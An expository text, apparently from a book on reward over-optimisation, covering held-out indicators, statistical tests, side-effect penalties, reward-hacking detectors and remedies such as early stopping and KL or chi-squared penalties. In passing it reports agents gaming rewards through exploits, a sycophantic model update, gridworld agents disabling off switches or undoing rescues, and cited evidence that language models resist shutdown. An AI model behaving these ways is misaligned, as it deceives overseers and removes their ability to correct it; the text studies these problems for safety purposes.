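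According to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary on the programming site daily.dev, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. It may also have grown more slowly than the pass rate from one generation of agents to the next, though the evidence for this was weaker. Even if that trend is real, the code was still getting better by the maintainers' standards, but by less than the test scores suggested.

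## Detecting damage to omitted quantities

METR could not tell whether training had made the coding agent's documentation worse, because it had no earlier model for comparison. A developer who wants to detect this kind of damage has to save a baseline and choose the checks and thresholds before optimisation starts. Afterwards the baseline may be gone, and it is tempting to pick checks and thresholds that make the result look good.

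### Planning the checks

The steps go in this order:

1. Fix the baseline, and keep a working copy so that testers can run it beside the optimised version under the same conditions.
2. Keep some indicators out of the objective. Testers measure these *held-out indicators*, but nobody optimises them or uses them to choose between versions.
3. Decide how large a decline in each indicator would matter, before seeing any results.
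4. Measure the full list at several stages of optimisation.
5. Test the result under conditions that the optimiser never sampled.

The best indicators to hold out are those likely to conflict with the objective, such as daylight when a designer is reducing an office's energy use. Signed gradients can identify these indicators with little computation.

Measuring at several stages matters because damage can come early or follow a real improvement. In the recommender example, utility is 16 both at the start and at (7, 7, 1, 1), so a designer who compared only those two states would miss the peak of 20 between them. The legal model that learned to sound like a lawyer lost much of its accuracy in the first tenth of training. A developer with measurements from several stages also knows which earlier version was better.

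Tests should cover conditions between the optimiser's samples as well as beyond them. Drela discovered how narrow his airfoils' improvement was only when he calculated the whole drag polar. For a language model, the equivalent test varies the language, the length of the conversation and the kind of user.

### How a held-out indicator wears out

An indicator stops being an independent check once a team uses it repeatedly to choose between versions, partly because a version can score highest by luck. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a system, all of which would answer 88 per cent of some type of question correctly in the long run, down from 90 per cent for the baseline. The team tests each version on 1,000 new questions. The scores scatter around 88 per cent with a standard deviation of about one point, and the highest will typically be about 90.6 per cent. If the team releases that version,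 it will believe it has improved on the baseline, although every version is worse.

A team that uses the indicator only to reject bad versions has a similar problem. Suppose the indicator catches a harmful version 80 per cent of the time, and the team keeps submitting equally harmful versions until one passes. The chance that one passes within ten attempts is 89 per cent.

Larger tests reduce the role of luck, but they do not stop repeated selection from favouring versions that score well on the indicator, even for reasons unrelated to the quality it stands for. The indicator then effectively becomes part of the proxy objective, and the team needs a different indicator to check what the expanded objective leaves out. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness from the start, because they counted the same kind of votes that the update rewarded.

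A team can keep its indicators useful for longer by using new questions for every test, recording how often each indicator has influenced a choice, and saving at least one indicator for the final decision.

### False alarms and missed declines

Testing many indicators produces false alarms. Suppose optimisation has left twenty indicators unchanged, and a developer tests each at the 5 per cent level, accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real indicators often move together, which makes the chance somewhat lower.

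The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each of the twenty indicators then has to meet a level of 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5 per cent. However, the stricter level makes a real decline harder to detect.

To detect a fall in a success rate from p₁ to p₂, a developer needs roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

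trials of each version. The value z₁ depends on the level of the test and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 per cent. The value z₂ depends on the *power*, which is the chance of detecting the decline if it is real, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. A fall from 90 to 88 per cent therefore takes about 3,800 trials per version. With the correction for twenty tests, z₁ rises to 3.02 and the number to about 7,300.

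| Trials per version | Chance of detecting the fall, one test at 5% | Chance with the correction for twenty tests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 6% |
| 3,800 | 80% | 41% |
| 7,300 | 97% | 80% |

A developer who runs 500 trials and finds no significant decline has learned very little, because the test would miss a real fall of two points five times out of six. Detecting a fall of one point takes nearly four times as many trials as detecting a fall of two.

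Some designs need less data. If both versions answer the same questions, the developer can ignore those on which they agree. For example, if 3 per cent of the questions go from right to wrong and 1 per cent from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. The developer can also test all twenty indicators at 5 per cent and repeat the test, on new data, only for those that raise an alarm. On average, one unaffected indicator will need a repeat test, and the chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 5 per cent. Repeating the test reduces power because a real decline has to show up twice, so two rounds with 80 per cent power each detect it 64 per cent of the time.

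### Guardrails and non-inferiority tests

An ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed and looks for evidence of a decline. This suits a developer looking for damage but not one who wants assurance that there is none, because a small, noisy test will usually find nothing. A *non-inferiority test* instead assumes that the new version is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out.

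The tester calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the indicator. Intervals calculated this way contain the true change in 95 per cent of such experiments. The version passes if the whole interval lies above the margin. The table shows three hypothetical results for an indicator with a margin of two points.

| Trials per version | Baseline | New version | 95% interval for the change, in points | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
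|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 89% | −7.0 to +5.0 | No significant decline | Fails |
| 20,000 | 90% | 89% | −1.6 to −0.4 | Significant decline | Passes |
| 5,000 | 90% | 86% | −5.3 to −2.7 | Significant decline | Fails |

In the first row, the ordinary test finds no problem even though the data are consistent with a fall of seven points. In the second, the decline is real but too small to matter by the standard the tester set in advance. If the two versions are equally good, passing with 80 per cent probability takes about 3,500 trials of each, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

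Companies that run online experiments can apply such tests to their guardrails. A shop testing a new page layout, for example, might optimise sales while requiring that loading time, refunds and complaints do not worsen by more than a fixed margin. Unlike in ordinary testing, having many guardrails does not call for a stricter significance level if a release must pass all of them, because a harmful version still has to pass the test for the indicator it damages. But harmless versions will often fail. With twenty independent guardrails and 80 per cent power on each, a version that changes nothing has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing all twenty. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 8,100 trials per version.

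A release that truly loses one point will almost always pass a two-point margin if the experiment is large. A company that compares each release only with the previous one could therefore lose ten points over ten releases without triggering an alarm. Comparing each release with the original as well would reveal the loss.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Guardrails cover only the damage that someone thought to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

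The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth had nothing to do with AI tools. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from the tools was 1.46 times. That estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

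There is little sign that developers gamed the target. Splitting work into smaller pull requests would have raised the count, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The obvious guardrail metrics were reassuring. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers who had merged AI-written code were no more likely to propose a bug fix within two weeks than to propose a new feature. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat.

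But the load on each code reviewer doubled, because the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
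| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares are of a growing total. On these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Whether this is damage depends on what the company wants from review. If review serves only to catch defects, the automated tools may have replaced it adequately, and the flat revert rate is some evidence that they did. But review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which none of the guardrails measured. He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

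The guardrails also had weaknesses. The merge rate drifted from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. A guardrail with a margin of five points would have detected this drop, though it may have had another cause, since developers' merge rates did not fall when they adopted AI. The merge rate also depends on how strict the reviewers are, so lenient review can keep it high while the code gets worse. The revert rate measures reverts as a share of all pull requests, so it can fall even when the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times.

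In another set of pull requests, monitoring only the share of code reviewed would have missed a decline in reviewers' comments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but the number of comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from its level in early 2024, for both human-written and AI-written code.

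### Measuring effects that nobody listed

Every check so far requires somebody to name the quantity first. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure side effects without naming particular quantities, by estimating how much an agent's actions limit what anyone could do afterwards. By this measure, breaking a vase has a much larger side effect than walking round it, because it rules out every future in which the vase is intact.

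Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a formula. A *state* is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state x to state y, and 0 if it cannot. (A version with discounting also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, the *relative reachability* penalty is

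d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states y. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The agent's reward at each step becomes its task reward minus β · d, where β sets how heavily side effects count.

A corridor with three squares and two vases, each either intact or broken, has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all 12, since it can break either vase at any time. After it breaks one, it can reach only the 6 states in which that vase is broken, so d is 6/12, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach 3 states and d is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the second.

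The measure is also limited because it counts possible states and treats them all as equally important unless someone adds weights. In the example, breaking k vases gives d = 1 − (½)ᵏ however many vases there are, so d for breaking a hundred is less than twice d for breaking one.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalised any action that changed how well the agent could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

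R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose an agent could collect 10, 8 and 6 from three auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and smashing some equipment would cut the second amount from 8 to 2. The penalty for smashing it is λ times the change divided by the total, or λ · 6/24. This comes to 0.17 with the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default. For a harmless step that changed the second and third amounts by 0.1 each, the penalty would be less than 0.01.

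The auxiliary rewards do not have to include anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five prevented side effects in one test. They argue that breaking things tends to make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer failed to specify.

### What to compare the agent with

Both measures depend heavily on the baseline, and a poorly chosen one can lead an agent to do harm it would not have done without the penalty. Researchers demonstrated this in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms a few squares wide in which the agent moves one square at a time.

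The most natural baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached. The agent would be penalised for that, so it takes the dish off the belt.

A better candidate is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

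The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that will break several steps later, the calculation must also simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in five gridworlds. "Yes" means that the agent behaved in the best way available.

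| Penalty | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch working | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a moving pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
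| AUP, counting only losses of ability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The relative reachability agent in this comparison used the baseline of never acting and was penalised only for losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed every test with their baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses. Penalising gains keeps the agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so would increase what it can do later, but it also discourages useful increases in the agent's abilities.

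These agents had perfect models of their small worlds. A version of AUP that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test at ordinary settings. The researchers also designed each gridworld to expose one fault, so passing all five is a minimum requirement, as Krakovna and colleagues say of their own tests.

### Larger worlds

The exact form of relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible outside very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states, in which patterns of living cells grow, spread and die. It concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before they could work in large, changing environments.

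In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, derived from random exploration of the game. Green cells appeared in neither the reward nor the penalty, so the researchers used them as a held-out indicator by measuring afterwards how far the agent had disturbed the green patterns.

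| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells, with others appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though only by a quarter in the last. The benefit also varied between sets of runs. In a separate experiment on the first task with the same settings, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent.

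A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells better than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, but it reduced the reward. In the third task, where cells appeared at random, the agent with this simpler penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP was also sensitive to the strength of its penalty. Its agent became more cautious at five times the default strength and stopped moving altogether at higher values. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in the environments where they had trained, so the comparison does not show how well this caution would carry over to new ones.

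Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that doing nothing is a suitable baseline for many real tasks. For example, an agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if the car would crash anyway when the agent does nothing, their penalty does not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in it.

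Offsetting is also harder to handle than the vase on the belt suggests. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent ought to undo this by closing the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but gives it no credit for closing the door afterwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline prevents harmful offsetting while encouraging the useful kind.

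Their other main objection is that many environments are chaotic, so any action, even walking across a room, eventually changes countless details of the world. An agent that predicts these changes accurately will be penalised for almost everything it does, and the penalty will be either strong enough to stop it acting or too weak to prevent real harm. The measures count how much changes, regardless of whether the change is bad. They also rely on Amodei and colleagues' assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

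*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents that write code or play text-based games. It replaces attainable utilities with scores from several evaluators and reports violation rates close to the chosen targets. This extends the penalty well beyond gridworlds but gives up part of its original aim, which was to

register damage that nobody had thought of by using random goals. Evaluators that score scope or safety register mainly what their designers had in mind. Exact relative reachability remains confined to small worlds.

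### Detectors that look for unusual behaviour

A developer can also put the optimised policy and a trusted one in the same situations and measure how far their choices differ. One common measure, the *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action. If a trusted driving policy brakes in 90 per cent of near-collisions and an optimised one in 60 per cent, the distance in those situations is 0.3.

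An average over all situations can hide a disagreement that occurs only in rare ones. If near-collisions make up one situation in a thousand and the policies agree everywhere else, the average distance is only 0.0003. The legal model's accuracy fell sharply while its KL divergence was still tiny, so a small distance does not prove safety. False alarms are also likely, because a policy that has improved also behaves differently from the old one. A large distance is therefore a reason to look at the situations where the policies disagree. The comparison also cannot reveal a fault that the trusted policy shares.

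Other detectors learn from labelled examples instead of comparing policies. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small neural network on records of AI agents working on computer tasks, some of which had earned their reward through an exploit. The network caught 83 per cent of the exploits while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest runs. A large language model used as a judge caught 71 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, and the researchers roughly estimate that it cost about ten thousand times as much per run.

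The detector relied mainly on what the agents wrote about their reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the detector caught only 8.5 per cent of the exploits. A second detector, trained without the text, caught 23 per cent. The exploits came from agents instructed to look for them, so the detector may do worse on exploits that arise on their own during training.

Even with the better figures, the detector would raise many false alarms if exploits were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an exploit. The detector would flag 83 of them along with 495 honest runs, so about one alarm in seven would be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms tire the people who respond to them, and that detectors also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of anomaly.

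These detectors look for gaming, so they would probably not flag honest work that leaves something out, such as the code that METR's reviewers rejected for missing documentation.

### Open-ended review

People can notice problems for which nobody has built an indicator, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update.

A review is more useful if the reviewers see the baseline and the optimised version side by side, without knowing which is which, and write down what has got worse before they see any scores. The experiments by Bond and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that they will probably miss things and giving them a number of problems to aim for. Reviewers should include people with different stakes in the result. A maintainer will notice missing documentation that a user would not look for. Testers can then use anything the reviewers find as an indicator and measure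 it on a larger sample.

Reviewers can examine only a limited number of cases, so they can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer always recognises it, reading 50 cases gives a 64 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires reading about 150 cases. Reviewers also cannot notice harm that takes longer to appear than the review lasts, such as users' growing dependence on a product.

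Measuring some quantities cannot show that an unmeasured one is unharmed unless we know something about how they are connected. In the recommender system, suppose the designers measure revenue, engagement and diversity at 5 each. If they know the resource limit, they can work out that the unmeasured quantity, well-being, is between 0 and 5, so it must have fallen from its original value of 7. If they do not know the limit, these measurements are compatible with any level of well-being.

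## Preventing and repairing the damage

The simplest repair is to add the neglected quantity to the objective. Damani and colleagues added calibration, and Drela added extra flight conditions. Both could calculate what they had left out. Designers who cannot calculate the missing quantity can use other remedies, which differ mainly in what the designer needs to know.

### Freezing omitted quantities and setting floors

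Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that has to leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer's proxy is true utility with those values filled in:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾).

Here s_J stands for the measured attributes and s_K⁽⁰⁾ for the starting values of the omitted ones. By Proposition 2, this proxy equals true utility U in every state the optimiser can reach, because the omitted attributes still have their starting values. Any gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in utility, and over-optimisation cannot occur.

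The result holds for any choice of measured attributes, but only if the designer combines them correctly. A proxy that gives them the wrong weights can still lower utility by trading one measured attribute for another.

Freezing can also rule out all improvement. Suppose the recommender system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with 98 of the 100 units of resource in diversity (C) and well-being (D). If the designer freezes both, A² + B² can be at most 2, so A + B cannot rise above its current value of 2. Utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. From (3, 3, 3, 3), where most of the resource is idle, the designer can freeze C and D and still raise utility from 12 to 18.81.

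A *floor* is less strict, because it lets an omitted attribute fall to a chosen level but no further. The table shows where the optimiser ends up if it maximises A + B starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), with the same floor on C and D.

| Floor on C and D | Final A and B | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.48 |
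| 7 | 1 | 16 |

A floor of 5 leads to the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5). Here the designer needs only a rough idea of how much diversity and well-being is enough, since any floor between 4 and 6 gives a utility of at least 19.48, and any floor between 1 and 7 leaves the system no worse than at the start.

The optimiser pushes each omitted attribute down to its floor (Theorem 1). A designer who sets the floor is therefore choosing the attribute's final level, and a minimum meant for emergencies will become the normal level.

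Enforcing a floor on an attribute also requires measuring it, and if the measure is poor, optimisation can still damage what it misses. Drela fixed an airfoil's thickness at one place, and his optimiser kept that thickness but thinned the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints in reinforcement learning only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Side-effect penalties try to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

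### Training towards a target score

Developers of language models can put the constraint on the reward itself. In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for training with several rewards at once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single learned reward model:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward model's score, with no penalty for moving away from the initial policy.
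2. Plot its scores against those of a more trustworthy "gold" model, and find the *proxy point*, the score beyond which further gains stop helping.
3. Train again, this time looking for the policy closest to the initial one whose score reaches the proxy point.

The last step usually relies on a *Lagrangian*, which turns constraints into penalties. With several rewards, training minimises

KL(π, π₀) + Σ μᵢ(θᵢ − rᵢ(π)),

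where KL(π, π₀) is the KL divergence of the policy π from the initial policy π₀, rᵢ(π) is the policy's average score on reward i and θᵢ is the target for that score. The algorithm raises the weight μᵢ while the score is below its target and lowers it once the score is above. Each reward therefore loses its influence when the policy has enough of it.

In the recommender system, A + B has a proxy point of 10 on the path from (1, 1, 7, 7). The feasible state closest to the start with A + B equal to 10 is (5, 5, 5, 5), so the method would find the best state.

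The second step is the difficult one, because a developer has to measure true quality, or something close to it, during at least one run that optimises too far. If the trusted measure leaves out documentation, for example, the target will omit it too.

Targets for several rewards also depend on one another. If engagement in the recommender system could not rise above 1, the best level of revenue would be 5.74 instead of 5. A developer who finds each target in a separate run may therefore miss the best combination.

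### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop without first locating the peak. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. One can therefore picture the proxy and the true reward as two directions in the space of possible frequencies. The angle between them measures how much they disagree, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

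An optimiser that starts away from any limit first moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees. The optimiser then reaches a limit on what any policy can do; a robot, for example, cannot be in two rooms at once. It has to move along that limit, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction, and each step adds less proxy reward than before. After enough turns, the true reward may start to fall.

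When the path is at an angle φ to the proxy, each unit of movement raises the proxy reward by cos φ times as much as it would if the path still pointed straight along the proxy. If the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, it is at most φ + θ away from the path. It can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer should therefore stop when the rate of gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, that is half the maximum rate.

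The same reasoning applies to the recommender system, where the proxy points along (1, 1, 0, 0) and true utility along (1, 1, 1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. On the path from (1, 1, 7, 7), the rate of gain is C/7.07 times its maximum. This reaches the threshold when C is 5, so the rule stops the optimiser exactly at the best state.

A designer who guessed 60 degrees would stop too soon, at (3.54, 3.54, 6.12, 6.12), and one who guessed 30 degrees would overshoot to (6.12, 6.12, 3.54, 3.54). Both would end with a utility of 19.32, but overestimating the angle is generally safer, because stopping too soon only gives up some of the possible gain. With a guess below about 8 degrees, utility would fall below its starting value of 16.

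Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including gridworlds and randomly generated ones, with 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world and its size. It could not have helped in the other cases, which had no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

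The guarantee depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but reliable measure of true reward, such as expert judgement. The angle is hardest to estimate when the proxy leaves out qualities the designer doesn't know about. If a proxy includes two out of four equally important qualities, the angle is 45 degrees, but if it includes two out of twenty, the angle is 72 degrees. A designer who has thought of only four of the twenty will assume 45 degrees and stop much too late.

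### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a rule in which the designer optimises the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stops, looks for a better proxy and begins again. The designer doesn't need an angle or a target, and only has to know whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. The rule does not guarantee any improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step.

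The direction can also be hard to know, because utility may depend on things nobody measures and the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. In the recommender system, utility peaks when the proxy reaches 10. If the designers noticed the fall and stopped only when the proxy had reached 14, utility would already have dropped to 16 and they would have lost everything they had gained.

The omitted quantities can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile agents, either of which could lead a designer to abandon a proxy that was doing good. A comparison group that the optimiser doesn't affect, like the unselected Holstein herd, helps to separate these causes from the effects of optimisation.

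For language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, prompts designed to provoke failures, safety tests and calibration checks, even if its reward-model score is high. Running the same checks during training would help the developer decide when to stop.

Someone must then be able to act on the signal. Neth points out that institutions may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing proxy, and that an AI system has to let people switch it off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

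Stopping an optimisation does not undo the damage it has already done. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update because it still had the previous version of the model. A town cannot reverse the demolition of 40 homes for a sewage works in this way, so it needs safeguards in place before the demolition starts.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to limit optimisation is to penalise the new policy for departing from a *base policy* that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues show how the size of the penalty should depend on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy.

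A traffic simulation shows why distance from the base policy matters. The policy that maximised average speed made autonomous cars block the ramps leading onto a motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so this behaviour was far from anything the base policy did.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

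true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how unusual the new behaviour is. It is based on the ratio of how often the new policy takes each action in each situation to how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The limit applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

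Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. A weaker correlation reduces the guaranteed gain, to only about 0.15 standard deviations when r is 0.3 and χ² is 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models already use a penalty based on KL divergence, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that this has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. The χ² penalty is much larger for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. If a behaviour's share rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence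 about 1.6. If the share starts at 0.01 per cent, χ² is about 2,500 but the KL divergence is only 3.9.

Their penalty also compares how often the policies reach each situation, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose in each situation. A medical policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step chooses almost the same actions, but over time the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single message, the two comparisons are equivalent.

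Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other settings:

- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, and the true reward was the patient's health.
- For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one.
- In a gridworld, a robot watered tomatoes but earned extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appeared watered.

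The table gives the true reward in each setting. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
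| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone did harm in every setting, but adding the chi-squared penalty produced a gain over the base policy. In traffic and glucose control, this gain was about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it was only 11 per cent, and the best penalty tested, a KL penalty on how often the policy reaches each situation, achieved 21 per cent. The pandemic proxy omitted a whole category of cost, and staying near the base policy limited the damage but gave the optimiser no information about that cost.

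These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who could not observe the true reward would have to choose the strength another way. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it depends on r, and estimating r requires a sample of the base policy's behaviour labelled with true rewards.

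The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement. The lower limit may never rise above zero, in which case the designer's safest choice is to keep the base policy. A policy that stays close to a poor base policy will keep many of its faults.

### Using several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and use the lowest score as the reward. The models' scores tend to be close together for familiar responses and far apart for strange ones. Suppose three models give a familiar response scores of 6, 6 and 5, and a strange response scores of 12, 4 and 3. The strange response has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but training favours the familiar one because its lowest score is 5 rather than 3.

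*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies such groups of models, called *ensembles*, using Gao and colleagues' setup, in which a gold model takes the place of people. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proposes training the policy against an adversarially chosen reward model. It attributes over-optimisation to uncertainty about the reward and to responses unlike those in the training data.

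Neither approach is designed to handle a quality missing from the data. If the people comparing answers never checked the sources, all the models in an ensemble may give a high score to a confident answer with invented sources, and their agreement will make the score look reliable. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the models agree more closely without adding information about the missing quality.

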